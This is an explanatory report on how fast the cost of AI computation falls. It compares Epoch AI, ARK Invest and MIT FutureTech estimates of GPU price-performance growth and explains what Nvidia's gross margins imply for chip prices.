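# Forecasting AI hardware and compute growth: how fast the cost of computation falls, and what chip makers' margins show

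## What do "cost per computation" and "gross margin" mean?

The cost of computation is the money needed to carry out a given number of arithmetic operations. It matters for artificial intelligence because building an AI model takes an enormous number of these operations, and each use of the model takes more. Forecasting the growth of AI computing therefore requires estimating how much companies will spend on it and how much computing a dollar will buy. Many forecasters assume that computing per dollar grows exponentially, at rates from about 30% to more than 100% a year. Their evidence comes from chip specifications, prices and company accounts, especially those of Nvidia, the American chip designer that received most of the world's spending on AI chips between 2023 and 2025.

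### Operations, formats and speed

An AI model consists largely of tables of numbers, and running it means multiplying those tables together. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, suits this work because it performs many calculations at once. The example below is Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022. Google and Amazon also design custom chips, the TPU and Trainium, mainly for their own data centres.

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication. Multiplying a table of M rows and K columns by one of K rows and N columns takes 2 × M × N × K FLOP, because each pairing of numbers needs one multiplication and one addition. For two square tables with 4,096 rows each, this takes about 137 billion FLOP. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second, written FLOP/s. Specification sheets often give speed in "teraFLOPS", meaning trillions of FLOP/s, which is easy to mistake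 for an amount of work.

A chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. The number formats FP32, FP16, FP8 and FP4 use 32, 16, 8 and 4 bits. Using fewer bits allows more operations per second but makes the results less exact. Nvidia rates the H100's general-purpose units at 67 trillion FLOP/s in FP32. It rates the units that only multiply matrices (tables of numbers) at 989 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 and 1,979 trillion in FP8. The specification sheet lists double these FP16 and FP8 figures, but the doubled figures apply only when half the entries in one of the matrices are zeros, in a pattern that lets the chip skip them.

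These are all peak speeds, which a chip reaches only if its arithmetic units are busy on every cycle. In practice, the units often wait for data from memory or from other chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated in a 2023 report that chips reach between 20% and 70% of their peak speed when training AI models. Engineers at Nvidia give a narrower range of 35–50% for a healthy system. However, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, found an average of only about 20% over two weeks across a collection of Nvidia's own large clusters.

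### Three meanings of cost

The literature most often measures the cost of computation by comparing a chip's purchase price with its speed, usually as price-performance, in FLOP/s per dollar. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $26,000 in 2025. Dividing 989 trillion FLOP/s by that price gives about 38 billion FLOP/s per dollar. The result depends heavily on the number format. A widely used chart, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar*, uses FP32 speeds, at which the same H100 at the same price provides only 2.6 billion FLOP/s per dollar. The chart leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings, as price-performance figures generally do.

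Production cost per unit of speed uses the cost of manufacturing the chip instead of its price. Epoch AI counts the logic die (the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic), the memory packaged beside it, the packaging itself, the units that fail during packaging, and the remaining parts of the module. It excludes servers, racks, and the research that went into the design. For the B200, a later Nvidia chip, Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* implies a selling price of about $32,000. Both measures divide by the same speed, so the B200's production cost per unit of speed is $6,400 / $32,000, or one fifth, of its purchase price per unit of speed.

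Price-performance and production cost need not move together. If Nvidia raised the price of a chip and nothing else changed, price-performance would get worse but production cost would stay the same. Data sets can also mix prices with production costs. Google and Amazon have mostly not sold their chips to outsiders, so Epoch AI uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners as the price. It acknowledges that this makes custom chips look more cost-effective compared with Nvidia's.

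Someone training a model cares about the full cost of a completed computation, which neither measure gives. That cost includes the chip, the rest of the server, power, the building, and the time when the chip runs below capacity.

An H100 shows how the parts add up. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) puts the cost of a server with eight H100s at about $190,000, or $250,000 with storage, networking and other items, which is $31,250 per chip. To cover the purchase price and interest, Epoch AI's cost model of a large American data centre charges 24% of the price of servers and networking to each year, equivalent to a five-year life with interest of about 6.4%. For electricity, the model assumes 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and adds 14% for cooling and other overheads. The H100 draws up to 700 watts.

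| Item | Working | Per year | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip, with its share of server and network | $31,250 × 0.24 | $7,500 | $0.86 |
| Electricity for the chip at full power | 0.7 kW × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 | $583 | $0.07 |
| Both | | $8,083 | $0.92 |

Patel and Nishball put the total cost at $1.42 per hour for each H100, before any profit for a company that rents it out. The difference of 50 cents has to cover the building, power for the rest of the server, staff, and whatever their financing assumptions add. Electricity for the chip itself is still a small part of the total.

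The remaining step is to divide the hourly cost by the work done in an hour:

cost per FLOP = hourly cost ÷ (3,600 seconds × peak speed × share of peak achieved)

Meta achieved 41% of peak when it trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 H100s, so 40% is a reasonable figure for a well-run system. At 40% of its peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, an H100 completes about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. The full cost is then almost exactly one dollar per 10¹⁸ FLOP (a billion billion operations).

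This result depends on the assumptions behind it. At the 20% of rated peak that Pedersen and colleagues observed, the same computation costs two dollars, and at the full rated peak it would cost 40 cents. A chip that is idle for a quarter of its life costs about a third more per operation, since the owner pays for the hardware either way. The assumed lifetime matters about as much. In Epoch AI's model, a data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year, but about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

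Full cost can also fall without any change in the hardware. Patel and Nishball ran the same training task, for a model the size of GPT-3, on 128 H100s with successive versions of Nvidia's software. Between January and December 2024, the share of peak 16-bit performance achieved rose from 34% to 54%, which makes each operation 37% cheaper if the hourly cost is constant. Price-performance at rated peak would not change. However, calculating full cost requires data that outsiders seldom have and insiders can get wrong. In one case from Pedersen and colleagues, the software for a training job on 288 GPUs reported 54% of peak, while counters on the chips showed 26%.

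Rent is different again, because it is a market price and moves with scarcity. The Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) said the hourly rent of an H100 rose from $2.69 to $3.28 within a month, apparently because companies that could not get newer chips turned to older ones. By mid-October 2026, the median advertised rent was $3.53 an hour, well above the $2.74 paid in actual transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Rent had risen even though the chip was four years old and its manufacturing cost had not increased.

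### Rates of exponential decline

A cost declines exponentially when it falls by the same proportion every year, rather than by the same dollar amount. If 10¹⁸ FLOP cost $1.00 today and the cost falls by 33% a year, it will be 67 cents after one year, 45 cents after two, 30 cents after three and about two cents after ten.

Authors state such a trend in several ways, and the annual growth factor g converts between them. It is the amount of computation a dollar buys in one year divided by the amount it bought the year before. If a dollar buys 49% more, g is 1.49.

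- The annual cost decline is 1 − 1/g. A dollar that buys g times as much computation pays for each operation at 1/g of the old cost.
- The doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln g, where ln is the natural logarithm. After T years a dollar buys g multiplied by itself T times, or g^T, as much as at the start, and solving g^T = 2 for T gives the formula. The cost per computation halves in the same time.

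The table applies these formulas to three rates. The first is Epoch AI's estimate for the AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025.

| Rate as stated | Growth factor g | More computation per dollar each year | Annual cost decline | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% more per dollar | 1.49 | 49% | 33% | 1.7 years |
| 40.8% more per dollar | 1.408 | 40.8% | 29% | 2.0 years |
| 53% lower cost | 2.13 | 113% | 53% | 11 months |

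"30% better" and "30% cheaper" are therefore different rates. Hardware that gets 30% better each year has a growth factor of 1.30, so its cost per computation falls by 23% a year. Hardware that gets 30% cheaper each year has a growth factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43, so a dollar buys 43% more computation each year. Over ten years, the first trend multiplies computation per dollar by about 14 and the second by about 35. The difference between the two rates grows as the percentage rises, because cost can't fall by more than 100% but computation per dollar can rise by any percentage.

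### Gross margin and the supply chain

Gross margin is the share of a company's revenue that remains after it has paid for the goods it sold:

gross margin = (revenue − cost of revenue) ÷ revenue

Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) gives revenue of $81.6 billion for the three months to 26 April 2026 and a cost of revenue of $20.5 billion. The difference is $61.2 billion, and the gross margin is 75%. On average, something that cost Nvidia $25 sold for $100.

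Rearranging the formula gives price in terms of cost: price = cost ÷ (1 − gross margin). A product with a 75% margin sells for four times its cost, and one with an 80% margin sells for five times its cost. When margins are this high, a difference of a few percentage points changes the ratio of price to cost a lot, so estimating production cost from margins requires an accurate margin.

Gross margin differs from profit because it does not subtract operating expenses such as research and development, which Nvidia's annual report (Nvidia, 2026) lists separately at $18.5 billion for the year to January 2026. Besides the cost of producing chips, Nvidia's cost of revenue includes warranties, tariffs, shipping and write-downs of unsold stock. It also covers networking equipment and gaming products as well as AI chips. The margin on a single chip can therefore differ from the company's overall margin.

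Nvidia owns no chip factories, and an AI chip passes through the hands of several companies before anyone trains a model on it:

- Memory makers, such as SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor.
- A foundry, usually the Taiwanese company TSMC, manufactures the processor to the designer's plans.
- The chip designer, such as Nvidia, buys these parts and services and sells the finished product.
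- Server makers, among them Hon Hai (also known as Foxconn) and Wistron, build the chips into complete machines.
- Cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the smaller CoreWeave, install the machines in data centres and rent out their use.
- AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, use the machines to train models and to serve them to customers.

Each company's selling price is part of the next one's cost, so a dollar figure for "a chip" means little without knowing who paid whom. One company can also fill several roles, as Google does by designing chips, running a cloud and developing models. Some AI developers buy hardware directly from Nvidia, while OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so the cost of its computation includes the cloud company's margin as well as Nvidia's.

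## Who says computing gets cheaper exponentially, and how fast?

The oldest evidence for exponential growth in computing per dollar comes from charts that cover more than a century. Investors and researchers have since made narrower claims about AI chips and about the price of what AI models produce. The rates in these later claims are mostly faster, partly because they measure different things.

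### A century of machines on one chart

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil each charted how much calculation $1,000 bought from 1900 onwards. Kurzweil's version, in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, runs from mechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so a constant exponential rate would appear as a straight line. Kurzweil's line bends upwards, which suggests the growth rate has increased.

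The economist William Nordhaus made a similar estimate in 2001, with prices adjusted for inflation. According to *Trends in the cost of computing* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, he found an average improvement of 55% a year since 1940, or tenfold about every five years. The rate was below 30% in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80% after 1980. AI Impacts estimated a rate of 78% a year, or tenfold every four years, over a later quarter-century, but found a slower rate in the years up to 2017.

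Charts like these combine different kinds of machines in one series. A mechanical calculator has no FLOP/s rating, so whoever makes the chart has to convert each machine's speed into a common unit, such as Nordhaus's "standardized operations". They also choose which machine represents each year. If they choose the one with the most calculation per dollar, the chart shows the best value available, which can differ a lot from what typical buyers got.

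A recent update of Kurzweil's chart illustrates the difficulty. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, extends the line to 2023 by adding a single device, AMD's RX 7600. This graphics card for video games performs 21.4 trillion FLOP/s in FP32 and cost $269.99, which gives 79 billion FLOP/s per dollar. The H100 provides only 2.6 billion per dollar in the same format, but AI developers buy it because they need its matrix units, memory and fast links to other chips. A table of AI chips, added to the essay later, lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, which is double its normal rate because it assumes that half the entries in a matrix are zeros.

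### Is the long-run trend faster than exponential?

The essay argues that the usual estimates, with doubling times of two to three years, are too pessimistic because they rely on recent data, which cover only the GPU era. Each computing technology starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens, but the century-long trend continues because new technologies replace old ones.

The author fitted a curve in which the exponent itself grows exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. It had fallen to 0.93 years by 2023. On this curve, computing would become about 1,000 times cheaper by 2030, compared with about 10 times on an ordinary exponential. Most of that difference comes from the assumed acceleration, since a constant doubling time of 0.93 years would make computing only about 185 times cheaper over seven years. The author fitted the curve by eye and called the 1,000-fold estimate rough,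 but would not guess below 100-fold.

There is some statistical support for faster-than-exponential growth. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* covers six historical data series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. In all six, statistical tests reject a constant exponential rate but not growth with shrinking doubling times. Failing to reject that pattern doesn't confirm it, however, and a curve that fits 150 years of data well can still miss a slowdown in the last twenty.

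One reader of the essay, a former chip designer, found such a slowdown in Wikipedia's record of the cheapest computing systems. Computing per dollar improved a hundredfold in the six years from 1997 to 2003. The next hundredfold gain took nine years, and the one after that, ending with the same RX 7600, took eleven, so the doubling time lengthened from 0.9 to 1.7 years. Someone who extrapolated the 1997–2003 rate from 2003 would have predicted a thousandfold gain by 2012, ten times the actual gain. This contradicts the essay's claim that exponential forecasts made at any point in the past century would have been too low.

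Other readers pointed to physical limits. Transistors cannot be smaller than atoms, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. The author replied that the argument concerns price as well as speed, so cheaper manufacturing could sustain the trend even if chips improved more slowly. Another reader added that Nvidia reportedly kept 80–90% of the H100's price as profit, which competition could remove. Cutting a 90% margin to zero would divide the price by ten, but after that the price could fall only as fast as the production cost.

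### ARK Invest's relative compute unit

ARK Invest, an American fund manager that specialises in new technologies, has made the most detailed claim about AI chips. Its analyst Downing (2022), in *Applying Wright's Law To AI Accelerators*, measured performance in "relative compute units", or RCUs. One RCU is the performance of Nvidia's K80, a data-centre GPU from 2014. Nvidia does not publish its prices, so Downing used estimates from industry researchers and added the cost of power, cooling and other overheads over three years of use.

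| Chip | Year | RCUs | Estimated price | Cost including three years of use | Cost per RCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | 2014 | 1 | $5,000 | $11,408 | $11,408 |
| P100 | 2016 | 3 | $10,500 | $15,840 | $5,280 |
| V100 | 2018 | 12 | $12,000 | $18,408 | $1,601 |
| A100 | 2020 | 38 | $15,000 | $23,544 | $620 |
| H100 | 2022 | 587 | $19,500 | $34,452 | $59 |

The cost per RCU fell by a factor of about 195 in eight years, which is a factor of 1.93, or 48%, a year. For comparison, Downing gives a decline of about 30% a year for Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years.

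Much of the decline comes from the H100, the last chip in the table. The cost per RCU fell by 38% a year from the K80 to the A100, and by 69% a year from the A100 to the H100. The H100 has 15 times as many RCUs as the A100, but its peak speed in the same article is only about six times higher. Even that compares FP8 on the H100 with FP16 on the A100. Shorter number formats also contribute to "Huang's law", the claim that Nvidia's chips outpace Moore's law. Downing argues that memory and faster links between chips also add to performance, but he gives no formula for combining these gains into RCUs. He puts the H100's advantage over its predecessor at "up to 9x".

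Using a factor of 9 instead of 15 would lower the eight-year decline from 48% to 45% a year. Errors in the estimated prices matter less: replacing ARK's $19,500 for the H100 with Epoch AI's $26,000 gives 47%. The long-run figure is therefore fairly stable in ARK's own unit, but it is hard to compare with price-performance in FLOP/s per dollar.

### Wright's law

Downing did not extend the 48% decline directly into the future. He used Wright's law, which relates cost to the total number of units ever produced. Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, studied aircraft manufacturing in the 1920s and found that costs fell by 15% each time cumulative production doubled. The general formula is:

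C(x) = C(1) × x^(−b), with b = −log₂(1 − L)

Here x is cumulative output, C(x) is the cost of a unit at that point, C(1) is the cost of the first unit, and L is the learning rate, the share by which cost falls each time x doubles. Downing estimated production volumes partly from Nvidia's financial statements and found a learning rate of 37.5% for RCUs, which makes b about 0.68.

Suppose an RCU costs $100 when manufacturers have produced one million of them. It then costs $62.50 at two million, $39.06 at four million, and $24.41 at eight million. After ten doublings, at about one billion units, it costs 91 cents.

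Because the formula doesn't include time, a forecaster also needs to know how fast cumulative output grows to turn a learning rate into a yearly decline. If cumulative output doubles n times a year, the cost after one year is 0.625ⁿ times the starting cost. A 48% yearly decline requires about 1.4 doublings a year, so cumulative output must grow 2.6-fold each year. If production grew more slowly, costs would fall more slowly.

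In ARK's forecast, Downing projected that the cost of one K80's worth of performance would fall from about $11,000 in 2014 to 5 cents in 2030. If the cost kept falling 48% a year from $59 in 2022, it would be about 32 cents in 2030. Reaching 5 cents requires a decline of 59% a year. At a learning rate of 37.5%, that takes about 15 doublings of cumulative output in eight years. The forecast therefore depends on a large acceleration in production as well as a stable learning rate.

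The fit is also weaker evidence for Wright's law than it looks, because a faster chip contains more RCUs, which both lowers the cost per RCU and raises the number of RCUs produced. If Nvidia sold the same number of chips every year at the same price but doubled their speed annually, cumulative RCUs would rise and the cost per RCU would fall, both exponentially. The data would then lie close to Wright's curve even if manufacturing experience had no effect. In ARK's table, RCUs per chip grew 2.2-fold a year, which accounts for most of the 2.6-fold growth in cumulative output that the fit implies.

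### From 48% to 75%

ARK projected a faster fall in hardware costs in its annual outlook for 2024. Using Wright's law again, it projected that the production cost of an RCU would fall by 53% a year. It expected better algorithms to lower training costs by a further 47% a year, for a combined decline of 75% a year through 2030.

The arithmetic is correct. The two savings multiply, because the second applies to what remains after the first. A 53% fall leaves 47% of the original cost, and a 47% fall then leaves 53% of that:

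0.47 × 0.53 = 0.249

The cost falls by about three quarters each year because hardware improves by a factor of 2.13 and algorithms by a factor of 1.89, which together make a dollar go about four times as far. This agrees with a later newsletter in which ARK Invest attributed roughly half of the decline to hardware.

In its 2024 outlook, ARK also expected training costs in 2030 to be more than 40,000 times lower than in 2023. This does not quite match a 75% annual decline, which gives a factor of about 16,000 over seven years. A factor of 40,000 requires a decline of 78% a year.

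ARK's estimates of the total decline have also changed over the years. ARK Invest's *The Cost of AI Training is Improving* (2020) put it at tenfold a year, or 90%. The main example was ResNet-50, an image-recognition network that cost about $1,000 to train in 2017 and about $10 in 2019. In early 2023, ARK Invest's *FYI* podcast gave 70% a year, citing a fall from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022 for training a language model as good as GPT-3. ForkLog's 2026 news report *ARK Invest sees AI‑infrastructure outlays hitting $1.5trn by 2030* again gives 75%. These rates are all for training a model to a fixed standard, so they include software improvements and are not rates for hardware alone.

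### Production cost and the price that buyers pay

ARK's 53% refers to production cost, which falls at the same rate as the price AI developers pay only if the chip maker's gross margin stays constant. Suppose production cost per unit of performance falls by 53% in a year while the margin rises from 60% to 75%. The price goes from 2.5 times the production cost to 4 times, so the buyer's price per unit of performance falls by only 25%. Prices could fall much more slowly than production costs for as long as margins kept rising.

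However, ARK probably did not measure production cost. The "unit cost" in Downing's table estimates what customers paid Nvidia, and the running costs are also the customer's. If the 2024 projection used the same kind of data, its 53% is a forecast of buyers' costs rather than production costs. A forecaster who took it for a manufacturing trend and then adjusted for changing margins would be correcting for margins twice.

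ARK Invest wrote in 2020 that "AI training chip costs have not dropped in tandem with unit hardware prices". The wording is confusing, but the examples concern what customers pay. Nvidia's price for a data-centre GPU had tripled over three generations, and Amazon had not lowered the rent of its V100s since introducing them in 2017. ARK attributed this to Nvidia's pricing power, since no competitor offered a comparable chip with as much software support. The price per computation can fall even when the price per chip rises, as the table above shows. But because Amazon kept the rent for the same chip constant, its customers saw no decline until they moved to newer hardware or better software.

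ARK also has a financial interest in the subject because it sells funds built around the technologies it studies, and rapid cost declines support its case that their markets will grow. Downing's 2022 article combined the cost forecast with a prediction of $1.7 trillion in AI hardware revenue by 2030. *8 Big Claims in Cathie Wood's ARK Invest Outlook* (Johnson, 2024), a review of the 2024 outlook published by the investment research company Morningstar, advised readers to be more skeptical of ARK's ideas and noted that some of its funds were among the worst performers of the past decade. Outsiders cannot recalculate RCUs from public specifications, which is a more relevant weakness than the funds' returns, since those have no bearing on chip costs.

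### The price of AI output

Some of the fastest declines people cite are for inference, which means running a trained model. Companies usually charge for it by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. The price of a token depends on the hardware, but also on the model's size and design, the software that runs it and the seller's margin.

Downing and Soja (2026), in *ARK Big Ideas 2026*, report that inference costs fell by more than 99% in a year by some measures. Their chart shows the price of models that score above 40 on an index of AI tests from the firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's o1-preview cost $28.90 per million tokens, and its gpt-oss-20B later reached the same threshold for $0.10. This 289-fold fall is between two different models, and the second is small enough to run cheaply on any given chip. In *AI Infrastructure*, a recorded presentation of the chapter,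 Downing described this as the falling cost of "a certain level of intelligence". That description is fair, but this cost is different from the cost of computation.

The chapter also compares chips running the same model, which gives an idea of how much hardware contributes. On a small model, the H100 produced 11 million tokens per dollar of total cost and the B200 produced 32 million, about three times as many. On a large model, the gain from the H200 to the GB200, a system that links many chips in one rack, was twelvefold. These gains are large for one or two chip generations but far below 289-fold.

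Other estimates cover different periods and use different methods. The investment company Vontobel's *Open vs. closed models* (2026) also gives a 99% fall in inference cost, but over three years, which is 78% a year, or a growth factor of 4.6. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* reports that a 2025 Epoch AI analysis found much faster declines, with a median of 50-fold a year and a range from 9-fold to 900-fold depending on the task.

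### Separating hardware from algorithms

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) tried to work out how much of the fall in output prices comes from hardware. They recovered price lists for April 2024 to November 2025 from the Internet Archive and combined them with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on three tests: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (software engineering). They then multiplied tokens by prices to get the cost of running each model on a whole test. Unlike per-token prices, this cost includes the effect of newer models often writing much more text before answering.

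They then fitted the following equation to each test:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit, ln(s / (1 − s)) for a score s between 0 and 1, stretches the scale near the top, where further gains are harder. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price for a fixed score. The main results leave out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, because a buyer would have had little reason to choose it on those grounds.

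| Test | Yearly fall in price | 90% confidence interval | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, after removing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | – | – |

The paper summarises the overall fall as 5-fold to 10-fold a year. The SWE-bench figure comes from only 13 data points, and its interval includes a rise in prices.

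The last two columns isolate the contribution of algorithms. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it, and changes in profit margins should matter less. Gundlach and colleagues then divided the price trend for these models by the gain from hardware, which they assumed cuts costs by 30% a year, a factor of 1.43. For GPQA-Diamond, dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves a factor of 3.2, which they attribute to algorithms in a broad sense, including better training data and more efficient model designs.

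The hardware step mistakenly uses a growth factor of 1.43 a year instead of 1.30, the factor implied by the title of the cited Epoch AI analysis, *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*. Correcting this small error raises the estimated contribution of algorithms from about 3.2-fold to about 3.5-fold. Epoch AI's newer estimate of 49% a year for AI chips gives about 3.1-fold, and ARK's 53% cost decline would give about 2.2-fold. The statistical uncertainty is larger than these differences, with a 90% interval of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold for open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond.

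The choice of models has a greater effect. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models, not only the best value at each time, the price for a given GPQA-Diamond score fell 1.2-fold a year, less than the assumed gain from hardware alone. They suggest that developers often optimise for things the test does not measure, such as speed. The threefold figure therefore describes the best-value models rather than the average model.

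The rate also depends on the level of performance. Prices fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. This helps explain why estimates from different tests and thresholds vary so widely. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates are lower than Epoch AI's, which they attribute to counting all the tokens a test requires, starting later and including almost ten times as many models per test.

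The best models have become more expensive to use, even though the price of a fixed result has fallen. The cost of running the top-scoring model on these tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because newer models are larger and reason at greater length. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the cost of training frontier models is also rising, by 3.5-fold a year, while the computation used to train them grows 5-fold. If both trends cover the same models, a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much training computation as it did the year before, and higher spending accounts for the rest of the growth.

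## How fast has AI hardware improved per dollar?

Researchers measure hardware progress separately from software and model design by listing chips' launch dates, rated speeds and prices, then calculating how quickly speed per dollar has grown. Most of their estimates since 2022 are between 26% and 49% growth per year. ARK's figure of a 48% yearly fall in cost is equivalent to 93% yearly growth in speed per dollar, nearly twice the top of that range.

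### Fitting a growth rate

The standard method is a regression, which finds the straight line that best fits a set of points. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, apply it as follows:

1. For each chip, record the launch date, the peak speed in one number format and the launch price.
2. Divide speed by price and take the natural logarithm of the result. Growth at a constant percentage rate then appears as a straight line.
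3. Plot the logarithms against the launch dates, and find the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible.
4. Convert the slope of the line into a yearly rate.

The line has the equation

ln(speed per dollar) = a + β × t

where t is time in years and β is the slope. The yearly growth is e^β − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ β. For 16-bit speeds, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs improved by 40.8% a year per dollar, which corresponds to a slope of 0.342. Speed per dollar therefore doubled about every 0.693 ÷ 0.342 = 2.0 years.

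The confidence interval depends on the number of chips and how widely they scatter around the line. This fit uses 68 chips, and the line accounts for 90% of the variation in the logarithms. The textbook formula then gives the slope a standard error of about 0.014. A 90% interval extends 1.67 standard errors either way, from 0.319 to 0.366, or 38% to 44% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues use a version of the standard error that allows for uneven scatter, so their interval differs slightly. Epoch AI's researchers usually bootstrap their intervals instead. They draw many random samples from the data, refit the line to each and see how much the slope varies.

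The confidence interval for the regression's slope reflects only how widely the data points scatter around the fitted line. If every recent price in the data is 20% too low, the points can still lie close to a line, and the interval will be narrow around the wrong slope. The regression also counts each chip model once, however many units the manufacturer sold, so adding a few unpopular products can change the estimated slope.

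### Estimates from 2017 to 2024

Some earlier estimates of the rate of improvement were much lower. In 2017, AI Impacts' *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow* reported that a tenfold gain used to take about four years but now took around twelve, a rate of 21% a year. One of its two data sources was a website that ranks GPUs by their score per dollar on a benchmark (a standard speed test). AI Impacts used archived copies of the ranking, with prices from the day of each copy, so an old GPU that had become cheap could appear alongside new ones.

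A 2019 analysis by Asya Bergal found that performance per dollar doubled every 4.4 years in FP32, a growth rate of 17% a year. In FP16 it doubled every 3.0 years, or every 1.8 years when she used the speed of an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step. She tracked the best value available at each date, which left nine data points for the 1.8-year estimate. Epoch AI considered that too few to trust.

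In 2022, Epoch AI assembled a larger sample by merging two existing data sets. It contained 470 GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021, many of them graphics cards for ordinary computers. FP32 speed per dollar grew 33% a year, doubling every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. FP16 speed per dollar grew at nearly the same rate among the 91 GPUs with FP16 ratings.

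The rate varied between subsets of the data. For the 57 GPUs that offered the best value in the month of their release, the doubling time was 2.95 years, significantly longer than for the whole sample. For 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train well-known AI models, it was 2.07 years. Epoch AI was cautious about the shorter doubling time because AI developers may have started buying better GPUs as their budgets grew. The subset was also small, and its interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years easily includes the overall rate. Epoch AI settled on about 2.5 years and called anything below two years or above three implausible.

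Price changes hardly affected the 2022 result. Speed alone doubled every 2.31 years in the same sample, only slightly faster than speed per dollar, so the typical launch price rose by just under 2% a year. Prices of the data-centre GPUs that AI companies buy have risen much faster.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) focused on 47 chips that were common in AI experiments between 2010 and 2023, including Google's TPUs. For the 33 with usable prices, FP32 speed per dollar doubled every 2.1 years (90% interval 1.6 to 2.91). The analysts adjusted launch prices for inflation and spread them over two years of use. For chips without a launch price, they used Google Cloud's rental price on 3 July 2023 and assumed that 40% of it was profit. The two kinds of price are hard to compare, because a 2023 rental price for a chip from 2017 or 2018 reflects the market years after its launch.

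Rahman (2024) published the next update, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*. Its 30% is the figure that Gundlach and colleagues misread as a yearly fall in cost. Del Sozzo and colleagues list it as 30% more performance per dollar, and Epoch AI's description of the method supports that reading because it refers to the rate of improvement in performance per dollar.

For the 2024 estimate, Epoch AI instead priced each GPU at one-eighth of the full cost of a DGX, Nvidia's own eight-GPU server. Each price therefore includes a share of the server and of the links between the chips. Epoch AI adjusted for inflation using an index of producer prices in the data industry rather than consumer prices.

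Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that 16-bit speed per chip grew by 36% a year. This figure doesn't account for the price of the chip, so it isn't a price-performance rate.

### Nvidia's data-centre GPUs

Del Sozzo and colleagues, of MIT's FutureTech research group, object that these samples give too much weight to chips that few AI developers use. They restricted their sample to the 102 data-centre GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025, and found launch prices for 68 of them.

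In this sample, the fitted growth rate of speed per dollar is 40.8% a year for 16-bit and 31.3% for FP32. Speed per chip rose faster, by 62.3% and 51.4% a year, but launch prices also rose by 14.8% a year. Dividing the growth factors for 16-bit speed and price (1.623 ÷ 1.148) gives 1.41, which differs slightly from the fitted rate because the speed trend includes the 34 GPUs without prices. If the chip can skip zeros in the data, speed per dollar grows by 49.7% a year for 16-bit and 39.6% for FP32, but many AI workloads cannot use this feature.

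Speed per dollar improved slightly less for the fastest GPU available. For the 18 top-performing models, roughly one a year, 16-bit speed rose by 68.7% a year and the price by 22.7%, so speed per dollar improved by about 38% a year.

Del Sozzo and colleagues also criticise Epoch AI for separating a chip's general-purpose units from its tensor cores, which only multiply matrices. They argue that the two compete for space on the same chip, so a single trend should follow whichever is faster. Their 16-bit series therefore switches to tensor cores in 2017, when Nvidia introduced them, and the jump in speed makes the fitted line steeper. The series starts with FP32 speeds because the GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016.

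These choices matter more for speed than for price-performance. The MIT group finds that 16-bit speed per chip grew 62% a year, while Epoch AI finds 36%. The estimates for 16-bit speed per dollar are closer, at 41% and 30%, and those for FP32 speed per dollar are almost the same, at 31% and 30%. Data-centre GPUs gained speed faster than other chips, but their prices also rose faster. A mixed sample cannot be the main reason for the remaining gap, because Epoch AI's 30% estimate is based on Nvidia's eight-GPU servers. The cost of the server and the different treatment of inflation are more likely explanations.

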